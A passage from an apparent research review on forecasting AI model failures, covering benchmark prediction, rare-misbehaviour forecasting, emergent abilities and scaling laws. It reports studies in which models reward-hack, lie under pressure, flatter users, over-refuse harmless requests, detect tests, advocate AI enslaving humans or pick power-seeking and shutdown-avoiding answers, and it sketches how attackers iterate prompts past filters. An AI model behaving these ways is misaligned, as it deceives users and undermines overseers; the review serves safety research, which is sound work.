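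When the scenarios differed, the method could still often rank the models on a question, but its AUROC for ranking the questions for a given model fell much closer to 0.5. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile across models, so in each scenario nine-tenths of the models had an AUROC no higher than this already low figure.

This matters for safety. Shang and colleagues' results suggest that evidence from one kind of task can help a company choose the better of two models, but is often little use to a provider that needs to predict whether its own model will fail on a question before deciding whether to let it through.

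*Beyond Scores* (2026) found better transfer between benchmarks in a narrower field. Its method predicted answers to new questions from the same mathematics benchmark with an average AUROC above 0.81, and answers to a different mathematics benchmark with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.81. It assumed that all the new questions were equally difficult and differed only in the skills they required. Two mathematics tests share many skills, so a model's algebra results on one help predict its results on the other. The competition's hidden benchmarks may have much less in common with the public ones.

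It also fits a 2022 result from Kadavath and colleagues, who trained language models to predict their own success. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the predictions were generally satisfactory but poor on new kinds of task. These results suggest that, before seeing any labels, the teams will predict fairly well which subjects are strongest, but will be much worse at predicting which questions in a new benchmark each subject will get wrong.

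### Whole benchmarks are easier to predict

Researchers have been much more successful at predicting a model's average score. When Arda and colleagues averaged SkillEval's predictions over all the new questions, the averages had a correlation of 0.989 with the models' real scores. IRTNet's correlation was higher, at 0.993, but it made large errors on individual benchmarks. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its correlation was only 0.718, compared with 0.966 for SkillEval. IRTNet overestimated a model on some benchmarks and underestimated it on others, so the errors largely cancelled in the overall average.

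A model's scores on a few benchmarks can also help predict its scores on many others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Its method could use a model's results on five inexpensive benchmarks to predict its remaining scores with a median error of 4.55 points. Some of that error may come from inconsistent testing, because the published scores come from different testers using different settings.

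Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tested how accurately a model's scores on 18 tasks can be estimated from a few of its answers. Using one answer per task as the model's score for that task gave an average error of 0.292 on a scale from 0 to 1. With eight answers per task, the error was 0.092. Their best method also compared the model's answers with those of other models, including answers to similar but not identical questions. This reduced the error to 0.126 with one answer per task and 0.073 with eight.

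Other models' records helped most when the new model had given only one answer. With eight answers, simple averaging was already fairly accurate. If the same pattern holds in the competition, the best teams' advantage over a counting program will shrink as the number of labels increases, unless they can also tell easy questions from hard ones.

Item response theory did poorly in the same test, with an error of 0.343 even when it had eight answers per task. Helm and colleagues explain that such methods generally need models to have answered the same questions, and in their data the models had often answered different ones. The competition's teams may face this problem too, because a budget of one or three labels leaves few questions that several subjects share.

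In CPC18, a contest on predicting people's choices between gambles, teams predicted a group's choices well but could not predict an individual's choices better than a simple average did. The contrast between averages and single answers from AI models is similar. A low median error on benchmark scores doesn't show that anyone can predict a model's next answer.

### From a winning score to a prediction ceiling

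If the organisers publish the best Brier score at each label budget, the results will show at least how much teams can predict from a subject's description, a question and a few examples. The difference between the scores at 0 and 31 labels will show how much the examples help. That would help a hospital or school judge whether 31 test questions are enough before it starts using a model, or if it needs several hundred.

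The winning score will measure a practical limit for teams that can't run the model. It won't directly measure the irreducible error, because if the descriptions of the subject and the question are complete, any error above the noise floor will be learning error, as in a trigger contest where teams see the whole input.

AIMS could clarify that limit by estimating the noise floor from the items that subjects attempted more than once. Suppose that at some budget a counting program, used as the baseline, has a Brier score of 0.21, the best team has 0.17 and the noise floor is 0.05. Fudenberg and colleagues' measure of completeness would then be (0.21 − 0.17) ÷ (0.21 − 0.05), which means the team has captured 25 per cent of what is predictable beyond the baseline. If the noise floor were 0.16, the same team would have captured 80 per cent.

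The organisers would also need to report how well the teams rank questions for each subject. A program that uses only each subject's average on a benchmark can get a good Brier score, as the counting example shows, but it can't help a provider decide which questions to refuse. AIMS gives teams a measure of calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual success rates, but a program that always predicts the correct average would get a perfect calibration score.

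The best score might also overstate how well a program would do on entirely new tests. AIMS collects responses that other researchers have released, so a language model inside a team's program may have been trained on results for some of the hidden benchmarks. The ban on web searches doesn't prevent this. A further check would be to score the winning programs on benchmarks created after their language models finished training.

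The largest gap for safety is that the competition scores correctness rather than misbehaviour. Wrong answers are common on most useful benchmarks, so a few dozen labels are enough to give a good idea of how often a subject fails. Serious misbehaviour is usually much rarer. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, 31 random labels have only about a 3 per cent chance of including even one case. Stronger models also get more questions right on most tests, so general ability is a good guide to correctness, but it may be a poor guide to whether a model will deceive a user or help with a crime.

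Some of the hidden benchmarks may still concern safety. AIMS releases the training data through its *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million responses from 781 subjects to 270 benchmarks. AIMS classifies 444,135 of the bank's items as safety items. They include attempts to hijack AI email assistants with hidden instructions, and a test called HarmBench. AIMS's *HarmBench* lists 81 subjects' replies to 400 harmful requests. Researchers have also begun to analyse such tests with statistics that estimate subjects' ability and items' difficulty. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did this for eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

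If the private pool contains similar tests, AIMS could publish the teams' scores on them separately. This would show whether the methods that predict wrong answers can also predict unsafe ones. However, researchers would still have written the prompts for a test, and a sample of a few hundred items could miss rare unsafe replies.

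## Can anyone predict which inputs trigger misbehaviour?

Predicting misbehaviour can mean three things. A company with a list of prompts may want to rank them by risk, so it can refuse the worst ones. Before releasing a model, it may want to know how often each known kind of misbehaviour will occur in real use. It would also like to foresee kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. The evidence on all three comes from single research teams rather than open challenges, and it is most encouraging for predicting the rates of known misbehaviour.

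### Scoring predictions of rare events

If a model misbehaves on 1 in every 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of containing no misbehaviour, so the result will usually look the same as for a model that never misbehaves. A tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, and one case is far too few to show which of two predictors is better.

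When misbehaviour is rare, even a very useful predictor can hardly improve on the Brier score from always answering "no". If 100 of a million inputs trigger misbehaviour, always answering "no" gives an almost perfect score of 0.0001. A team might find a group of 1,000 inputs that contains 80 of the 100 triggers, and give each input in the group the correct probability of 0.08 and every other input 0.00002. A provider could then prevent 80 per cent of the misbehaviour by refusing that group, which is a thousandth of its traffic. Yet the team's Brier score would be 0.000094, only 6 per cent better than always answering "no".

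The AUROC for the same predictions is 0.90, which looks much better but doesn't show that 920 of the 1,000 flagged inputs are harmless. A third option is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Giving zero probability to something that then happens results in an infinitely bad score, so always saying "no" is no longer safe. Over the million inputs, a predictor who says 0.0001 every time has a total log score of about 1,021. The team's total is about 515, which is roughly half the error, whereas the Brier score showed almost no gain.

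Williams and colleagues used a log score for the formal tests of their GPT-5.4 forecasts. With this score, one bad miss can outweigh many small successes. Their forecasts scored slightly worse on average than the previous model's rates, but correcting the forecast for calculator hacking alone would have made them score slightly better.

### Ranking inputs by risk

Researchers who study ranking mostly avoid the problem of rarity by using tests in which misbehaviour is common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks totalling 5,255 prompts. They applied item response theory, treating a safe reply as a correct answer. They estimated the prompts' properties from three-quarters of the models, then tested how well replies to a few prompts could predict the remaining models' full scores.

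About ten prompts, chosen one at a time to suit each model, were enough to rank the new models almost correctly on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. The errors in the predicted scores were 18 to 34 per cent smaller than with ten random prompts. This advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 prompts, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

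These predictions are about a model's total score, but a provider that wants to refuse risky prompts needs to know which prompts the model will fail. Another of the team's results suggests that this is much harder to predict. A 40-prompt test could not distinguish 41 pairs of models on any of the benchmarks, yet the two models in such a pair had different outcomes on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. A prediction of "safe" or "unsafe" based on those nearly identical ability scores would be the same for both models, so it would be wrong about one of them on each of those prompts. Some of the disagreement may be chance, because the comparison used one reply per prompt and the models the team retested did not exactly reproduce their earlier results.

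A predictor also has to know what kind of misbehaviour a prompt tests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A single "safety" ability explained only 47 per cent of the variation in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks, while three abilities explained 77 per cent.

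Predictors may do better if they can see how the same model answers related questions about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on medical decisions, a game in which players have hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. In the medical task, a model read a patient's details and answered 16 questions. Three asked how likely the patient was to have chronic kidney disease, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to order a test. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers depend on one number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. If P is the probability that the model decides "yes", then:

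ln[P ÷ (1 − P)] = α + β × ln[z ÷ (1 − z)]

The constants α and β differ from question to question, and the researchers estimated them from training cases. For each new case, they worked out z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out z from the 13 decisions and used it to predict the three probability answers.

For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of answers in the right order. Weaker models were much less predictable. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate even when the researchers estimated the constants in two domains and tested them in the third. These models also came closest to following instructions such as "act if the chance is above 20 per cent", which probably helps explain why their decisions were easier to predict.

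This is good evidence that a capable model's decisions can be consistent enough to predict from its other answers, but ordering a kidney test is not misbehaviour. Chance also limited the predictions. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce.

Asking a model about its own misbehaviour works much less well. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models on nine tests, which covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, demographic bias and breaking rules while using tools. They divided each test into conditions and measured how often each model misbehaved in each condition. In a sycophancy test, for example, the conditions were exam subjects, and misbehaving meant dropping a correct answer when the user objected. They then compared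 several ways of predicting the conditions in which a model would misbehave most often.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
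| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' answers about themselves therefore predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison is a little unfair, because the 0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels some noise. In a fairer test that took one model's answers at a time, the answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they contained almost no information specific to the model that gave them. Larger models did no better. The answers were also too flattering. For harmful behaviours, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

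The best predictor in the table uses measurements of other models on the same test and needs no answers from the subject model. Its correlation averaged 0.53 but varied widely between tests. It was 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model games the way a task is scored, and 0.73 for lying under pressure. On one test of whether agents break the policies they are given, it was −0.09, and no other predictor in the table did better than 0.24. Other models are a good guide only where models tend to fail in the same places. These results are all for groups of inputs, whose rates should be easier to predict than single replies. PredictaBoard's programs, which had to rank individual exam questions, mostly did about as well as chance.

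### Estimating how often a behaviour will occur

A test might contain a thousand prompts, while a popular chatbot receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from test results to the risk of failure in deployment, even when no test prompt has produced a failure.

The researchers call a prompt's rate of misbehaviour its elicitation probability. Of two prompts that the model refuses in every test run, one may have an elicitation probability of one in a million and the other one in a thousand. As people send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise, and the researchers wanted to know how fast.

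Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n it often follows a simple rule:

−ln p(n) = C ÷ nᵏ

C and k are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the source of the prompts. Taking logarithms again turns the rule into a straight line, ln(−ln p(n)) = ln C − k × ln n. The researchers measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test and keep the ten highest. If the test has 1,000 prompts, the riskiest gives the point at n = 1,000, the second riskiest gives the point at n = 500, and so on. They fit a line through the ten points and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

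Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the rule it does so with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failures among the first 1,000 prompts would have good reason to expect some later.

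To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of the tests they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less work than generating many replies and reading them.

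The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error over all the settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the 28 per cent of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

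As a baseline, the researchers fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the test prompts instead of a line to the riskiest ten. The baseline's forecasts were off by a factor of about 250 on average. They underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The gap in average error was much wider for forecasts of how many requests would have an elicitation probability above a given threshold, where the new method was off by a factor of 6 or 7 and the baseline by more than 2,000.

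Many small risks can also add up. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63 per cent. When the researchers forecast this combined risk from 1,000 requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

They then tried two more realistic tests. In one, they generated at least 100 replies to each request instead of calculating the probability of a fixed sentence. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. In the other, they wrote 100,000 different sets of background instructions for a model and gave it multiple-choice questions on which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer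 were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. But the method's advantage was much smaller when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a forecast is most needed. In those cases the average error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and forecasting for a large chatbot's traffic would require extrapolating much further. The straight line may continue that far, but nobody has tested whether it does.

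Measuring small elicitation probabilities directly takes many replies. If a prompt causes harm once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 500 replies has only about a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The researchers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its replies, and correct for the alteration by giving less weight to replies that the original model would rarely produce. If 10 per cent of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The method can still miss a kind of harmful reply that the altered model seldom gives.

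For everyday misbehaviour, a company can estimate rates more directly by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. They also asked the simpler question of whether each rate would rise or fall with the new model. For forbidden content, their simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe reply in those tests, so they gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

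Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this probably reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which the previous model's rates would also show. In the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next, though updates to the product may explain part of this. A forecast of a single rate may therefore be accurate only in some weeks.

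Replaying real conversations also makes the model less likely to detect a test and behave differently as a result. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of those from real use and a similar share of those from simulated conversations.

Outsiders have to make predictions without a company's private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection to predict the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in five OpenAI models. They found that 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as misreporting finished work,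 than for the rest. Since nearly all the predictions were within a factor of 11, a few extreme misses must account for much of that difference. The difference is still a concern, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations from 2023 and 2024, and people increasingly use models as agents.

### Foreseeing a new kind of misbehaviour

All these methods start with a named behaviour, because someone has to define a case before anyone can count cases. Williams and colleagues also looked for behaviours that were not on their list. Before the release of GPT-5.4, they registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. They later ran an automated audit on a sample of about 700,000 replies and found none. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing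 fewer than ten times. The prediction was therefore correct if the audit reliably detects any behaviour that appears ten times.

There is little evidence on whether the audit can predict new kinds of misbehaviour. The team knows of only one significant new kind in ChatGPT across the series of models, the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. The team established only afterwards that the audit would have found it before release. New kinds are also so uncommon that it is easy to be right by predicting that none will appear. And this kind of audit finds problems in a model that already exists, which is easier than predicting them from the developers' training plans.

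In the best-known case of unforeseen misbehaviour, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes existing language models that were trained further to write computer code with security flaws. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and advocated that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the researchers added a harmless reason for the flawed code to the training data, such as a lesson on computer security. Someone who knew only what code the models would learn to write could not have predicted which models would misbehave.

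Before publishing, the researchers asked people who didn't know the result was surprising to predict it. Owain Evans, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the respondents to this "little survey" did not expect the result, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, describes the respondents as experts who found the result highly unexpected.

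This is useful evidence because the researchers asked for predictions before the result was public, so hindsight couldn't influence the answers. But neither account gives the number of people asked or the probabilities they assigned. The experiment also became known because its result was surprising. Experts may correctly predict dozens of dull results for every one like this, and a survey on a single result can't show how often they are wrong.

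In a summary of the interview, Qureshi describes another experiment that surprised the group. The team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a person's favourite composer. The facts all fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified itself as him. An auditor who checked the facts one by one would have had no reason to object to them.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects without training the model. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its internal activations. They then multiplied this average by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it answered test questions. They reasoned that the average contains faint traces of what the training would teach, and that adding it amplifies them.

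In one set of experiments, the training data was designed to make the model favour a particular animal, person or place, but looked unrelated to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, named each one when asked for its favourite.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
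| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were quite close. The method got the direction right for Reagan but missed almost all of the increase, and it predicted a rise for New York where there was a steep fall. Searching the data for keywords or having GPT-4o read it detected nothing in any of the four cases, so the method found a signal that these simpler checks missed.

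The team also predicted how often the model would give unsafe replies after four other kinds of harmless-looking or flawed training. After training on ordinary instructions with no safety content, for instance, the rate rose from 40.75 to 44.85 per cent, while the team had predicted 52.10. In three of the eight experiments on this model, a guess of no change would have been more accurate. These results also overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result for each experiment. A real forecaster would have to choose the strength in advance.

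The method also depends on asking the right question. Wang and colleagues could predict a preference for pandas because they knew to ask about animals. Someone who applied the method to the insecure code before emergent misalignment was known could have got a warning only by thinking to test the model on subjects unrelated to programming.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A prediction ceiling applies to inputs from a particular source, such as a month of ordinary conversations. People who want a model to misbehave change their prompts in response to what it refuses, so those prompts have no fixed distribution for a predictor to learn.

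Suppose a predictor catches 99.9 per cent of the harmful requests in a sample of past traffic. An attacker who tries 1,000 different requests, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection, has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse that request and share it with others. Soon the predictor may miss most of the harmful requests the company receives, even though it still catches 99.9 per cent of those in the original sample.

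The attack increases the learning error, because a rule learned from earlier prompts no longer fits the new ones. It doesn't make the model more random. If the company retrains its predictor, the attackers can adapt again, so the predictor's accuracy may never settle.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limitation. They assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that people trying to misuse the model don't adjust their requests to its answers. A behaviour correctly forecast at one in a billion for ordinary prompts could become common once someone finds a prompt that produces it. One reason *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives for measuring probabilities too small to matter in everyday use is that a change in the inputs can make such behaviour much more likely.

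An organiser could still collect a fixed set of past attacks and measure how well teams predict which ones succeed. The score would reflect the knowledge and patience those attackers had at the time. Public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to make models misbehave, don't score predictions made in advance. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. The number of failures people find in a contest depends on how many of them searched and how hard they tried, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use.

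## Can anyone predict which capabilities appear in larger models?

To predict what a larger model will be able to do before training it, developers have to train smaller models and extrapolate. This works well for one quantity, the loss in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The loss is the average log score of those predictions, so lower is better. It falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, following a curve that researchers call a scaling law.

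Developers want to know whether a new model will write working software or help someone make a weapon. Few people care about the loss itself, which is a much poorer guide to these capabilities.

### Fitting a scaling law

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula. For a model with p parameters trained on d tokens:

loss = E + A ÷ pᵃ + B ÷ dᵇ

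E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict a text from its beginning. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little text. If a is 0.3, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the parameter term, say from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. Researchers train models of several sizes, record their losses, and find the five constants that fit best. They can then predict a larger model's loss by putting its p and d into the formula.

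The fit depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned each model's training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not get a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, which probably explains why other researchers had found laws fitted to small models unreliable.

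Even a well-fitted law's predictions become uncertain far from its data. When the team repeated the fit with separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged farther away, because the estimates of E varied widely. When the team compared two model designs, their prediction of which would eventually have the lower loss depended on whether they assumed the same E for both.

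### From loss to test scores

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, whereas a test score may depend on a handful of tokens. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step at which predictability disappears. Across five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the results on each question followed the computing power used in training.

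On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. But a model's choice also depends on the other options, and once the researchers took those into account, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking the answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore them.

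Suppose that, on a multiple-choice question, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives the correct option 4 per cent and the same wrong option 5 per cent. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the correct one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think that scaling laws for the wrong answers' probabilities may be possible.

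The loss is still useful for comparing designs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have about the same abilities once they reach the same loss. A developer can therefore use the loss to choose the better of two designs, even without being able to predict which abilities the model will have.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which extrapolating from small models would have failed. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores typically stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA models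 needed 68 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Experts have also misinterpreted a lack of improvement as models grew. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

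*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
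| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy per token rises in almost equal steps, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the first three models can't do the task and that the ability appears suddenly near the end.

The researchers tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that the small models scored slightly above chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. They also found that two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. The LaMDA models' jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when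 the researchers used the Brier score, which is stronger evidence than the 92 per cent figure because those two rules may simply be common.

Other researchers found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance began to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

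*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also criticises the measure of suddenness that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to screen BIG-Bench. The measure divides the total range of scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the range is 85 and the typical change is 10, so the measure is 8.5. That is too low for the ability to count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a jump.

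Chance in training may also explain some apparent jumps. Zhao and colleagues point out that scaling plots usually show a single training run per model size, so a jump may appear even if the probability of a successful run has been rising gradually.

All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the famous jumps, especially in arithmetic, but not all of them. The explanation is also of limited help to forecasters, who often still have to predict the all-or-nothing score because users need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong line may not run. A small error in predicting a smooth measure, such as accuracy per token, becomes a large error in that score. If a forecaster expects 90 per cent accuracy per token and the model reaches 93, the model will get all of a ten-token answer right 48 per cent of the time instead of 35. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six emergent tasks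 was already improving in models whose scores were flat, but this did not enable them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

### Learning from past results

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, used machine learning instead of a formula to predict BIG-Bench scores. They collected 56,143 results from 51 models in six families. Their program predicted each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

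When the team held out results at random, the program's R² was above 0.95. This was a fairly easy test, because the program might have to predict a model's score with two worked examples when it already had the scores with one and three. In the hardest test, the team removed all of one model family's results on a set of tasks. The program still had that family's results on other tasks and other families' results on those tasks, and its R² fell to 0.86. Much of the remaining accuracy probably comes from differences in how easy the tasks are and how strong the models are.

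Emergent tasks were only slightly harder to predict than the rest. A modified form of arithmetic, known for its sudden jumps, was among the easiest, probably because the program had been given related results with similar jumps. The program also predicted some jumps that never happened. Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones.

Every model family and every task appeared somewhere in the training data, so the main results show that the program could fill gaps in a table of known results. They provide little evidence of how well it would predict the abilities of a new model. Someone forecasting the first model to acquire an ability has no record of another model acquiring it.

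### Predicting the scores of larger models

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often test scores follow a simple curve as the loss falls. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was very noisy, had no trend, or jumped.

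The 39 per cent figure depends partly on how the researchers ran the experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's models had an up-and-down pattern while another group's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On another test, BoolQ, one group's results seemed to have no trend because its models' losses were too similar. A wider range of models might therefore have made more of the 46 tasks look predictable. Some tasks that don't fit one simple curve may also fit another.

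Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by predicting the score directly from the training compute C:

−ln Q = A ÷ Cᵏ

Q is the accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If a model starts at an accuracy of 0.4 per cent and each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, successive increases raise the accuracy to about 6, 25, 50, 71 and 84 per cent. A smooth formula can therefore produce a curve that starts flat, climbs steeply and levels off.

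The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average. Two-step methods, which first predicted the probability of the correct answer and then converted it into a score, were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, and errors in the first step grew in the second.

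These forecasts are good, but the team made them under favourable conditions. All the models had the same basic design and training recipe. When the team switched the training data to ordinary web text, results on code and maths fell to chance, so compute predicts a score only for a given mixture of data. More importantly, the team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Scores near chance are noisy, so this is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the case that worries safety researchers most, in which none of the smaller models has the ability yet.

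Krajewski and colleagues also describe a forecast across a much larger gap, from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of its compute. The average improved smoothly, although performance on some individual problems got worse before it got better.

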